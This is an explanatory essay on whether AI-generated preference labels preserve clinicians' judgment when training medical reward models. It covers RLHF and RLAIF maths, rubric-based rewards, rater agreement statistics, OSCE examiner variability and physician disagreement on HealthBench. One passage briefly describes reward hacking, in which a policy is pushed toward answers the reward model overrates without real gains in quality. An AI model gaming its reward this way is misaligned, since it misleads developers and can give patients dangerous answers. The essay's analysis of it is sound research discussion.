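# Do Synthetic Preference Labels Preserve Expert Clinical Judgment in Reward Models?

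## How a reward model learns from clinicians' preferences

Developers usually train medical language models in stages. A model first learns to predict text, then learns to imitate good answers written by people, and finally learns from judgments that one answer is better than another. The last stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It uses a reward model, a second model that learns from these judgments to give any answer a numerical score. Clinicians are the obvious judges of medical answers, but their time is expensive, so developers increasingly use another language model to make the judgments instead. This is known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

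Suppose a 68-year-old woman writes that she has had a new headache at one temple for two weeks and that her jaw aches when she chews. She asks whether she should see a dentist. Answer A says in three sentences that the two symptoms together can be signs of an inflamed artery, that the condition can blind her, and that she should get medical help today. Answer B takes a page to explain tension headaches and strained jaw joints, recommend soft food and painkillers, and suggest seeing a dentist if she is no better in two weeks.

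A clinician who compares the two answers picks A because jaw pain on chewing is a warning sign that, together with the headache, points to temporal arteritis, also called giant cell arteritis. The NHS's *Temporal arteritis* page tells anyone who suspects it to ask for an urgent appointment, and notes that treatment starts before tests confirm the diagnosis because of the risk to vision. The disease usually affects people over 50 and can cause permanent blindness if untreated, according to the Northern Irish government page *Giant cell arteritis (temporal arteritis)* on nidirect. SDCEP's guidance for dentists, *Giant cell arteritis*, describes jaw pain that eases when the jaw rests, which sounds much like a joint problem, so answer B is an understandable mistake.

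### From a label to a changed policy

The clinician's choice becomes a preference label, which holds the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Her reason for choosing is not in it. To turn many such labels into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here P is the probability that a rater picks A over B, and the rewards r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers to this question. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give σ(0) = 0.5, meaning the rater is equally likely to pick either answer.

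Suppose the reward model initially scores longer responses higher and gives A 0.4 and B 1.2. The difference is −0.8, and σ(−0.8) is about 0.31, so the predicted probability that a clinician picks A is 31%. The clinician actually picked A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, here −ln 0.31 ≈ 1.17. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce this penalty, which raises r(A) and lowers r(B). If the rewards are 1.5 and 0.3 after many labels, the difference is 1.2, the predicted probability is 0.77 and the penalty has dropped to 0.26.

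Adding 100 to both rewards would change none of this. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that pairwise labels can determine only the differences between rewards. A reward of 1.5 therefore means nothing by itself. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap between two rewards from clinicians' votes. If eight clinicians in ten would choose A, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. The gap therefore measures how one-sided the vote is. A near-unanimous vote about tidy layout produces a larger gap than a split vote about a missed arteritis, regardless of how much each mistake would harm a patient.

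Developers then use the reward model to train the policy, the language model that will talk to patients. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a constraint, the policy would drift towards anything that scores well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual objective is the average reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. A larger τ keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

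This objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds between two answers by e^(gap/τ), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. Suppose the starting model writes answer B nine times as often as answer A. With a gap of 1.2 in A's favour and τ = 0.5, the multiplier is e^2.4, about 11, and A goes from one in ten answers to slightly more than half. If the reward model had still scored B higher by 0.8, as it did early on, A would have fallen to about one in 46.

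Liu and colleagues warn that training at this step pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including kinds of answer that were rare among the labelled pairs, for which the scores may be wrong. When the reward rises but real quality does not, researchers call it reward hacking. Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the labels, a method called direct preference optimization, but this method uses the same Bradley–Terry formula and the same labels.

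### What the labels distinguish

In its simplest form, a reward model is a weighted sum of features of the question and answer, and the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on how the features of A and B differ. A feature that both answers share, or both lack, cancels out. If no labelled pair compares an answer that catches the arteritis with one that misses it, the labels contain no information about how much weight catching it deserves. When several features differ at once, a single label cannot show which ones mattered. Answer A was shorter, named a disease, sounded more alarming and told the patient to go today, and any of these could explain the preference until there are other pairs in which they vary separately.

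*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well clinicians' choices reflect safety. More than 736 clinicians made 26,804 blind comparisons of model answers and scored answers from −2 to +2 on separate criteria. In the 5,168 comparisons with full scores, the chosen answer scored no higher than the rejected one on harmlessness 46% of the time and on accuracy 39% of the time. Chosen answers also tended to be longer.

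The title slightly overstates these results. The chosen answer was worse on harmlessness in only 4% of comparisons, so most of the 46% are ties, and choosing between two harmless answers is not a failure of judgment. Elhassan and colleagues also report that surface features explain slightly more of the choices than safety scores do, but they count completeness as a surface feature, and completeness can affect safety, as when an answer leaves out the warning sign. The data do establish that a large share of expert preference labels carry no information about harm, and that a reward model cannot distinguish these labels from the rest. This is a narrower claim than the title's, but it still matters for training.

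The way developers build the pairs can narrow the signal further. *PrivMedChat* (2026), a project on privacy-preserving training for medical dialogue, builds its pairs without anyone comparing answers. It treats the physician's original reply as the chosen answer by default. A small general model, Llama-3.1-8B, writes the rejected one under instructions to act as a non-expert and avoid detailed differential diagnosis (listing possible causes). A filter discards pairs whose wording is too similar, which leaves some 10,000 to 50,000. These pairs teach a reward model to tell a doctor's reply from a deliberately vague one. They include no choices between two competent answers, such as the one that requires a clinician's judgment in the case of the woman with the headache. The reward model could also tell the replies apart just as well by consistent differences in style between the doctors' writing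 and Llama's as by medical content.

### Three ways to replace the clinician

The most direct substitute is to have a language model label the pairs and leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), from Google, describes the standard method. The model judge receives instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and then a text with two candidate answers. It first writes out its reasoning. The researchers then take the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and turn them into a soft label, such as 0.6 to 0.4, which holds more information than the winner alone. The judges were biased by the order of the candidates. When the researchers swapped the two, the largest judge still chose the same position in 18% of cases and the smallest in 56%. They therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

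People still shape this process by writing the posts and conversations that the answers respond to, the definitions of quality in the instructions, and the examples. Lee and colleagues also chose among prompts by comparing the judge's labels with existing human labels. A medical version also needs clinical criteria. The template in *ProMedical* (2026) gives the judge a list of criteria for each question and tells it to ignore length, style and fluency unless the list mentions them. Someone has to put a criterion such as "recognises possible temporal arteritis" on that list, and length may still influence the judge despite the instruction.

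A second approach, which Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, uses no pairs. Instead, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 while the policy trains. The reward is the average of the ten scores weighted by the probability the judge gives each, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A judge that puts 20% on a 6, 50% on a 7 and 30% on an 8 gives 7.1, or about 0.36 after a linear rescaling. An ordinary reward model learns from answers the policy wrote early in training, so it becomes less reliable as the policy changes, whereas the judge scores each new answer directly. Humans contribute only the training questions and the wording of the scale, which for Lee and colleagues' summaries was little more than 1 for awful and 10 for perfect. With such a scale, the reward for a medical answer depends directly on how the judge interprets "perfect".

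Rubrics record more of an expert's judgment. A model, a clinician or both write a list of criteria for each question, and a model judge checks which ones an answer meets. The fullest medical example is *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the Chinese company Ant Group. It began with 7,034 medical questions, each with a pair of model answers that ordinary users had already compared. Three physicians relabelled every pair, and the majority decided. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 items using that decision, one physician corrected it, and a second had to agree to the result. Three quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round.

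Lyu and colleagues condensed the finished rubrics into 119 general principles, sorted by things like urgency and how much the patient has left unsaid, and settled their wording with physicians. GPT-5.1 then used the principles to write rubrics for another 16,872 questions that no physician had worked on. During training, a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, marked which rubric items each answer met. In a test on other questions, its marks matched the reference 87.6% of the time, but the reference marks came from another model, GPT-4.1, rather than from physicians.

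*Health-SCORE* (2026) likewise abstracts reusable criteria from human-written rubrics, in this case those of HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations. The method assumes that such rubrics contain general criteria that carry over from one question to another. It also gives every selected criterion the same weight during training, which discards the clinician's judgment, recorded in the original weights, of how much each criterion matters. For example, a rubric for the headache question might have five criteria: the answer names the arteritis, sends her for care today, explains common causes, gives self-care advice, and reads clearly. Answer A meets the first two and answer B the other three. With equal weights, B scores 0.6 and A scores 0.4. With weights of 10, 10, 3, 3 and 2, A scores 0.71 and B scores 0.29.

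### Three meanings of "erode"

The worry that synthetic labels erode clinical judgment can refer to any of three problems, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A careless or erratic judge makes more random errors, occasionally picking B over A for no consistent reason. These errors go in both directions, so over many labels they largely cancel out in the ranking.

Synthetic labels can also systematically shift what earns reward. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists the familiar biases of model judges, which favour longer answers, the answer shown first, and text from models like themselves. In the paper's framework, the judge's preference probability for each pair differs from the human one, so more of the judge's labels only give a more precise estimate of the wrong probability. Adding a few human labels does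 not generally correct this.

The third is the loss of rare distinctions. Suppose the clinician's preference depends on a warning sign in two pairs out of a hundred. A judge that gets only those two wrong agrees with the clinician 98% of the time, but a reward model trained on its labels gets no examples in which the response that heeds the warning sign is preferred. This can happen even if the judge isn't biased. It may rely on what is usually true, for example that a headache with a sore jaw is harmless.

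All three meanings treat the clinician's label as the thing to preserve, which somewhat overstates its reliability. Lyu and colleagues' three physicians were unanimous on only 55.2% of pairs, so a synthetic label that differs from one physician's choice may match the choice of the other two.

### Few expert labels or many synthetic ones

Developers have a limited budget, so they choose between a small number of expert labels and a much larger number of synthetic ones. Lee and colleagues estimate that a synthetic label costs 6 cents and a human one 67 cents, based on short Reddit texts, GPT-4's prices at the time and ordinary annotators. Experts would cost more. Lyu and colleagues report 632.2 hours of physicians' work at $24 an hour, for a total of $15,172.80, or roughly $2.16 per question for three labels and a checked rubric. That averages less than five and a half minutes of physician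 time per question, shared among everyone who worked on it, which seems short for the work involved. At 6 cents each, the same money would buy about 250,000 synthetic labels.

As a rough calculation, suppose an expert label is wrong 15% of the time and a synthetic one 25%, purely at random. For two answers of nearly equal quality, the information in a label is proportional to (1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate, which gives 0.49 for the expert label and 0.25 for the synthetic one. Three expert labels therefore carry about as much information as six synthetic ones. The same money buys 36 synthetic labels, which together provide about six times as much information as the three expert labels. Synthetic labels also cover more kinds of question, which seems to help. Lyu and colleagues held total compute fixed and got steadily better results on the hard part of HealthBench as they increased the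 number of distinct questions from 1,000 to 20,000.

If the model judge misreads jaw pain on chewing every time it comes up, the 36 labels on those cases all repeat the same mistake, and three physicians are more useful than any number of such labels. Which source is better therefore depends not only on accuracy per label but also on price and on whether the errors are random, biased or concentrated in rare cases.

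### Agreement, reliability and validity

Studies of clinicians and of model judges report their results in several different units. Agreement is the simplest, the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. Its weakness is that raters agree often by luck when one verdict is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_c the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

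A clear demonstration comes from veterinary medicine. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, had two examiners' verdicts on the left eyes of 60 dogs, judged fit or unfit for breeding:

| | Examiner 2: fit | Examiner 2: unfit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Examiner 1: fit** | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| **Examiner 1: unfit** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
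| **Total** | 53 | 7 | 60 |

The examiners agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%. But both called nearly all the dogs "fit", so chance alone would produce agreement of (58 × 53 + 2 × 7)/60², or about 86%, and kappa is only 0.18. Kowalska and colleagues then rebalanced the table to 27 agreed "fit" and 26 agreed "unfit", keeping the same seven disagreements. Agreement stayed at 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77. A low kappa can therefore result from a rare category as much as from poor raters, and comparing kappas across studies with different mixes of cases is unwise.

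Macro-F1 shows more directly how well a rater does on the rare category. For each category, F1 combines two rates: the share of cases the rater put there that belong there, and the share of cases belonging there that the rater found. Macro-F1 is the average of these F1 scores, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. For the dogs, F1 is 0.94 for "fit" and 0.22 for "unfit", and macro-F1 is 0.58. In the three-category example in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, 87% of cases are classified correctly, while macro-F1 is 0.69.

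The same gap opens up with medical judges. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, trained a model called PrecepTron to score clinical reasoning as physicians do, and made it see rare scores more often in training. When they left that step out, accuracy on one task hardly moved, but kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51, because the judge had drifted towards the commonest scores. (Theirs is a weighted kappa, which punishes large disagreements more than small ones.)

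For scores on a numerical scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated. If the total variance is 10, with 6 from differences between answers, 1 from differences in raters' strictness and 3 from everything else, the ICC for a single rater is 6/10, or 0.6. Some versions leave strictness out of the total, which gives 6/9, or about 0.67, so two studies can report different ICCs for the same data.

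Kappa and the ICC measure reliability, which is how far scores would stay the same with other raters, other cases or another day. Validity is how far the scores reflect the quality they are meant to measure. A judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly reliable, but it would pick the answer that sends the woman with the headache to her dentist. High agreement with physicians is better evidence of validity than consistency alone, but its value depends on the physicians' judgment. Buckley and colleagues note that PrecepTron takes on the preferences and biases of the panel whose scores it learned from. If that panel overrated long answers, the judge would learn to overrate them too, and its measured agreement with the panel would rise.

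## How much clinical examiners agree, and why they differ

A judge trained to match a panel of physicians can only be as good as the panel, so it matters how much physicians agree. Medical schools have studied this for half a century because they pass and fail students on examiners' judgments. Until the 1970s, the clinical exam usually consisted of one long case and a few short ones. Critics objected that oral exams in particular were neither objective nor reliable, and in 1974 John Stokes's critique of clinical exams recommended a checklist "to improve reliability", according to *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins* (2026). A year later, Harden and colleagues published the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, which most medical schools now use in some form.

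### How an OSCE runs

*Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory* (Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues, 2016) analyses a typical example, the final exam at Mexico's national university. Over two hours, each student spends six minutes at each of 18 stations, with two rests. At ten stations the student takes a history from a trained actor or volunteer playing a patient, at three the student examines a simulated patient, and the others involve tasks such as reading X-rays. One examiner stays at each station and marks every student who comes through against that station's checklist. At 13 stations the examiner also rates the student's communication from 1 to 9.

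The exam has many stations because a student who does well on one case may do badly on the next, which researchers call case specificity. Having many stations also limits how much a single harsh examiner can affect a student's result.

To find out how well this works, researchers use generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed. It treats each station score as a sum:

score = overall mean + candidate + station + examiner + residual

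The candidate part is how much better or worse the candidate does than others across the whole exam. The station part is how easy the station is, and the examiner part is how generous the examiner is. The residual is whatever remains, such as the effect of a candidate knowing a lot about headaches, an examiner disliking the candidate's manner, or a recording error. Analysts estimate the variance of each part, called a variance component, and these components add up to the total variance of the scores.

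If all candidates meet the same stations and examiners, a strict examiner lowers everyone's marks equally and the ranking stays the same. The reliability of a ranking based on n stations, called the generalizability coefficient or G, is then:

G = V(candidate) / (V(candidate) + V(residual)/n)

When candidates have to reach a fixed standard, strictness and difficulty count as error as well, and the corresponding coefficient is lower.

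The Mexican exam had one examiner per station, so Trejo-Mejía and colleagues could not separate the examiner's effect on scores from that of the station or the patient. Homer (2022), in *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, could separate them because he had data from 442 sittings of PLAB2, in which 862 examiners worked at different stations on different days. Doctors trained abroad take this British exam before working in the UK. It also has 18 stations, and the examiner at each gives up to 4 points in each of three domains (data gathering, clinical management and interpersonal skills), plus an overall grade.

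| Share of variance in station scores | Mexico City, 278 students | PLAB2, 17,604 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| Station | 11.4% | 5.7% |
| Examiner | not separable | 15.9% |
| Station combined with site or exam version | 32.7% | not estimated |
| Site, version or sitting | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Residual | 51% | 66.5% |

In PLAB2, differences between examiners affected station scores more than differences between candidates did. Examiners may have had a similar effect in the Mexican exam, which ran at six sites with different examiners. There, 12.7% of the variance came from the same station producing different scores at different sites. Patients and rooms also differed between sites, but differences in examiners' strictness probably explain part of this variance.

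With Homer's components, G for 18 stations is 0.685/(0.685 + 4.013/18), or 0.75, as he reports. For one station it is 0.15. A medical school can therefore learn very little about a doctor from one examiner's score on one case, although much of the reason is case specificity rather than the examiner.

Trejo-Mejía and colleagues report a much higher G of 0.93, but this does not follow from their table. The student component is 17.65 and the residual is 187.37, so the usual formula gives 17.65/(17.65 + 187.37/18), or 0.63. This is probably the better figure, and it is in line with the 0.62 to 0.68 they cite from three other exams. Reliability is no better in physical therapy exams, for which *A systematic review and meta-analysis of measurement properties* (2021) gives a pooled value of 0.55 for Cronbach's alpha, a related measure of consistency between stations.

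### Hawks, doves and wrong decisions

Examiners call their strict colleagues hawks and their lenient ones doves. To estimate their effect on results, Homer estimated the score each candidate would have received from a typical examiner at a typical station. He then recalculated the pass mark with borderline regression, a common method that sets the mark at the score predicted for a performance graded "borderline". The pass mark fell by about three percentage points, 1,750 candidates who had failed would have passed, and no one who had passed would have failed. Homer calls the comparison hypothetical because the real exam adds a safety margin to the pass mark.

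In *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs*, Homer (2023) reanalysed the same data, modelling scores and overall grades together. He found that examiners differ both in how generous they are and in how far apart they place weak and strong performances. Strictness accounted for 34% of the variance that remained after accounting for the grade, and the difference in spread accounted for another 7%. At single stations, about one pass/fail decision in ten changed when he replaced the actual examiner with a typical one. Over the whole exam, 3.3% of candidates had wrongly failed and 0.4% had wrongly passed. Unlike in the first analysis, the correction raised the pass mark, by about one point. Homer attributes the contradiction to the assumptions of the two models, the second of which treats the overall grade as free of error even though the same examiner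 awards it. The more useful result seems to be the drop in wrong decisions from one in ten at single stations to about one in 27 over the whole exam, since it shows how much combining 18 separate judgments can reduce the effect of examiner differences.

Averaging works less well when candidates meet different groups of examiners. Large medical schools run several circuits of the same exam in parallel, and each student sees only one group. *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2021) compared eight such groups directly by having examiners from each score the same films of six students at Keele University. For students of equal ability, the strictest group would have averaged 18.6 points out of 27 and the most lenient 20.5. That gap is 1.3 times the standard deviation of the students' ability. Correcting for it would have changed the result for between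 one and 18 of the 113 students, depending on the pass mark. Each group had a dozen examiners, so averaging across a dozen is evidently not always enough to cancel out differences in strictness. At Paris-Saclay, however, examiners contributed much less variance than the recommended limit, as *Variance due to the examination conditions and factors associated with success* (2024) reports.

Preference labels avoid much of this problem. A hawk is strict with both answers in a pair, and an examiner who bunches scores together still ranks the better answer higher, so neither habit changes which answer wins. Both habits matter when clinicians score answers from 1 to 10 or decide whether an answer meets a criterion. Pairwise labels are still affected by disagreement about particular answers, which in these exams is part of the residual.

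### What averaging keeps and what it discards

Suppose one rater's scores have an intraclass correlation of ρ. The average of k raters keeps this shared part of the variance whole and shrinks the rest to (1 − ρ)/k. The reliability of the average is therefore:

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.43, two raters together have a reliability of 0.60 (0.86/1.43), four have 0.75 (1.72/2.29), and eight have 0.86, so the first few extra raters help most.

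The figure of 0.43 often appears in discussions of medical AI, usually as a measure of how well clinicians agree with each other. It comes from *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led project that tests language models on medical tasks. Twenty clinicians scored subsets of 56 model outputs for accuracy, completeness and clarity, with at least two clinicians per output. The 0.43 is an intraclass correlation for the average of two clinicians' scores, which is equivalent to about 0.27 for one clinician. Reaching 0.60 would therefore require averaging the scores of four clinicians, and reaching 0.75 would require eight, twice as many as if 0.43 applied to a single clinician. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.30 to 0.59 for the two-clinician figure.

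The same caution applies to studies that report very high agreement. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts rated diagnoses and prescriptions from AI models and doctors. The reliability of their average rating ranged from 0.75 for instructions on how to take the medicine to 0.94 for the Western diagnosis. For a single expert, these figures correspond to about 0.37 and 0.76. It seems reasonable that experts agree more on what the disease is than on how to explain the treatment.

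In ClinAlign, three physicians were unanimous in their preference on 55.2% of answer pairs. If each physician had to choose one of the two answers, two physicians agreed on about 70% of pairs on average. Chance would give 50%, so kappa is about 0.40, and the formula gives a reliability of roughly two thirds for the three physicians together.

These calculations don't show that the average is right. The formula treats whatever raters share as signal, including their shared mistakes, and individual differences as noise. Suppose four physicians score answer B, which sends the woman with the headache to her dentist. Three find it thorough and kind and give it 4 out of 5. The fourth once saw a patient go blind from arteritis and gives it 1. The average is 3.25, a decent score, even though the answer is dangerous. Adding more physicians like the first three would make the average more reliable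 and bring it closer to 4.

### Three accounts of why raters differ

The fourth physician's score may be noise or information, depending on why raters differ. In *Seeing the 'black box' differently*, Gingerich, Kogan and colleagues (2014) draw three explanations for these differences from research on supervisors who watch trainees with real patients. They regard the explanations as compatible, and different ones may fit different kinds of judgment.

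On one account, raters differ because they do not know the criteria or misapply them, and training can correct this. Many supervisors compare a trainee with themselves, which is a poor standard if their own skills are weak. Some guess at a trainee's motives instead of recording what the trainee did, and some raise a mark to avoid an awkward conversation. If such errors are the main cause of disagreement, there is a correct judgment, and a rater who applies the criteria faithfully will reach it. Using a model judge with a good list of criteria would then remove noise, as would training physicians better.

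The evidence that training improves agreement is weak. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies, most of which had examiners score recorded or acted performances and discuss the differences. Some studies reported better agreement and others no change, and in several the trained examiners simply became stricter. Longer training did not reliably help. *Determining the influence of video based benchmarking VBB on examiner variability* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 171 examiners from 12 UK medical schools, in which one group watched and discussed two benchmark videos before scoring. That group's scores varied about as much overall as the control group's, although Thampy and colleagues note that its examiners became more accurate on borderline performances. This matters for reward models because labels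 are often most informative on close pairs.

Examiners may differ partly because written criteria leave a lot to the examiner's judgment. Those interviewed for *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment* (2025) had all received the same instructions and marking sheets, but they had different expectations of what a student would do. One had made their own additional score sheet. Thampy and colleagues describe how some examiners dismissed the benchmark score and kept their own view when the expert panel's reasons did not convince them.

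On a less hopeful account, examiners are fallible in ways that training cannot fix. People can hold only so much in memory, so they fill gaps with what they expect to have seen. Gingerich and colleagues cite experiments in which examiners gave an average trainee lower marks after seeing a strong one and higher marks after seeing a weak one, apparently without noticing. They add that a longer checklist could make this worse by giving examiners more to remember. On this account, the differences between examiners are still errors, but haphazard ones, and the remedy is to collect more judgments or rely less on human judgment. Gingerich and colleagues raise the possibility of replacing examiners with algorithms, and mention a program that could tell novice from expert surgeons by their hand movements.

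This account is the most favourable to synthetic labels. A model judge does not tire after forty answers, and a developer can run it ten times on the same question and average the results. But while averaging removes most haphazard human errors, it does not remove a bias built into the model, such as the preference for one position that Lee and colleagues found. A fair comparison would therefore test the model against both a single physician and the average of several.

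The remaining explanation is that raters differ for meaningful reasons. An experienced physician draws on the patients she has seen to pick out what matters in a complicated encounter. A neurologist and a family doctor may notice different things about the same answer, and both may be right. Gingerich and colleagues suggest that schools could collect such judgments until no new interpretations appear, rather than until the average settles, and keep the minority views. If physicians differ in this way, a synthetic label loses more information about their differences as it gets better at predicting the typical physician's choice.

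However, the third account is a weaker argument against synthetic labels where developers would otherwise have pooled the physicians' votes than where they would have kept the physicians' reasons or individual views. An ordinary reward model discards those reasons and views anyway and keeps only how divided the physicians were. A model judge can preserve that information too if it reports a probability close to the real split, but not if it is equally confident about split and unanimous votes.

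Gingerich and colleagues suggest that which account applies depends on the task, and they compare the range of acceptable performance to the width of a football goal. The goal is narrow for inserting a central venous catheter, because evidence and checklists specify how to do it, so differences between assessors are mostly undesirable. It is wider for breaking bad news, since what suits one patient may not suit another. A single medical answer can involve both kinds of task. Examiners have little room for legitimate disagreement about whether the woman with the headache needs care today, but much more about how far the answer should frighten her when it tells her so.

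### Physicians judging AI answers

Clinical examiners judge people, but a reward model learns from judgments of text. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report the largest study of how physicians differ on AI answers. They used 60,896 judgments that OpenAI had collected from 186 physicians. For each judgment, a physician read a conversation and a model's answer, then marked whether the answer met one criterion. The judgments covered 34 criteria and 29,511 distinct combinations of conversation, answer and criterion, which they call cases. Nearly all cases were judged by two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

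Borgohain and Mariathas split the variance in these yes-or-no marks much as Homer had split exam scores. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4%, differences between criteria for 15.8%, and the residual for 81.8%. Few physicians were consistently strict or lenient, perhaps partly because a yes-or-no question about a stated criterion leaves less room for general strictness than a 12-point scale. When the researchers removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, overall disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas contrast the 2.4% with the 0.43 from MedHELM, but the 2.4% is the share of variance due to physicians' leniency, which should be low, while the 0.43 measures how well clinicians agree, which should be high.

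The 81.8% residual does not measure disagreement between physicians, because the statistical model has no term for the individual answer. If one answer plainly meets a criterion and another plainly fails it, the difference between them goes into the residual even if every physician agrees on both. In an OSCE, some of that difference would count as the candidate's ability.

The published rates allow a rough correction to the 81.8% of variance not explained by the criterion or by physicians' leniency. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two of them marking at random would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35% of cases. They actually disagreed on 22.5%, which gives a kappa of about 0.37. Two physicians therefore share roughly 37% of the variance, including the 15.8% due to the criterion. Leniency accounts for another 2.4%. This leaves about 61%, still most of the variance,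 for disagreement over particular cases and for inconsistency.

Physicians agree more on some questions. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), they judged only whether answers to clinical questions were correct, and the average kappa between two physicians was 0.61. A third opinion settled 92% of the unresolved cases. Kappas from different mixes of cases are hard to compare, but higher agreement is expected here because many of HealthBench's criteria concern what a good answer should do, not only what is true.

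### Missing context and real ambiguity

The most useful finding in the HealthBench study is that physicians disagreed more often when a prompt was unclear or left out information, but hardly more often when medicine itself had no clear answer. In a separate exercise, a group of physicians had labelled some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Physicians disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% where medicine had no clear answer, and 28.0% where the prompt was unclear or incomplete. The odds of disagreement in the last group were 2.55 times as high as with no uncertainty.

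A plausible explanation is that physicians fill gaps with their own assumptions. If the woman with the headache had not given her age, one physician might picture a 30-year-old who grinds her teeth and another a 70-year-old at risk of blindness, and they would judge the same answer differently. When the evidence is divided, however, both may know this and expect the answer to reflect it. The result comes from comparing different prompts, not from an experiment, so something else about the vaguer prompts could contribute. Still, before replacing physicians, developers could try the simple step of giving them better-specified questions. The result also complicates the comparison with a model judge, because a model that always fills a gap in the same way would look more consistent than the physicians even if its assumption were no more likely to be right.

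But the uncertainty labels account for only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas found no difference between physicians working inside and outside their specialty, though they had to guess the specialties from the cases each physician had marked. Features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion predicted disagreement only slightly better than chance, and numerical representations of the full text did no better than chance. Physicians did agree more on clearly good answers than on middling ones, but this is partly because the researchers used the same physicians' marks to measure the quality of an answer. Developers who want to send only the contentious cases to several physicians do not yet have a good way to find them.

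The remaining variation is a mixture of two things that the design cannot separate. A physician may have a settled view of this particular answer that her colleagues do not share, or she might have marked it differently on another occasion. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call the first pattern noise and the second occasion noise. To tell them apart, researchers need the same physician to judge the same case twice, and no physician in the HealthBench data did. The exam studies have the same gap, since PLAB2 candidates sit each station once in front of one examiner.

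Evidence from pathology suggests that inconsistency could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had classed as atypical, a borderline category, and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. From this, Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the residual, but they acknowledge that they have no repeat ratings to test the guess. Borderline biopsies are also probably harder to judge than most health questions.

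The case for synthetic labels depends heavily on whether physicians would give the same ratings twice. If they often contradict themselves, a model that predicts their average judgment removes noise. If they mostly repeat their unusual verdicts, the same model removes stable views, some of which may come from experience that other physicians lack. A repeat-rating study would still not show which of those views are right, because a physician can be consistently wrong. For example, one who once missed a case of arteritis might now send everyone with a headache to hospital. HealthBench's conversations are synthetic, as Bedi and colleagues point out, so there are no patients whose later diagnoses could show who was right.

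## What checklists capture of expert judgment and what they miss

Writing down what physicians should look for can make their judgments more consistent. OSCE checklists and the rubrics that developers turn into rewards both do this. The usual objection is that experts cannot write down everything they know, so these lists leave out part of their judgment.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". According to *The use of tacit and explicit knowledge in public health*, he thought that people acquire such tacit knowledge through practice and struggle to put it into words, but he did not regard it as separate from the knowledge they can state. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus went further in *Mind over Machine* (1986), which describes five stages of skill: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. *Diagnosing intuition* explains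 that their model draws on the distinction between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle. In the model, a novice follows rules, while an expert responds to the situation without working through them.

If Polanyi is right, a checklist leaves out part of what experts do, but they could still score better on it than beginners. On the Dreyfuses' account, experts could score worse than beginners because they no longer take the steps that earn points.

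### Experienced doctors with low checklist scores

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared clinical clerks (medical students on placements), family practice residents and experienced family physicians, with 14 people in each group. Each participant interviewed two actors playing patients for 15 minutes apiece. An examiner filled in a yes-or-no checklist of what the interview covered and gave global ratings of how the participant conducted it. The experienced physicians got the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores.

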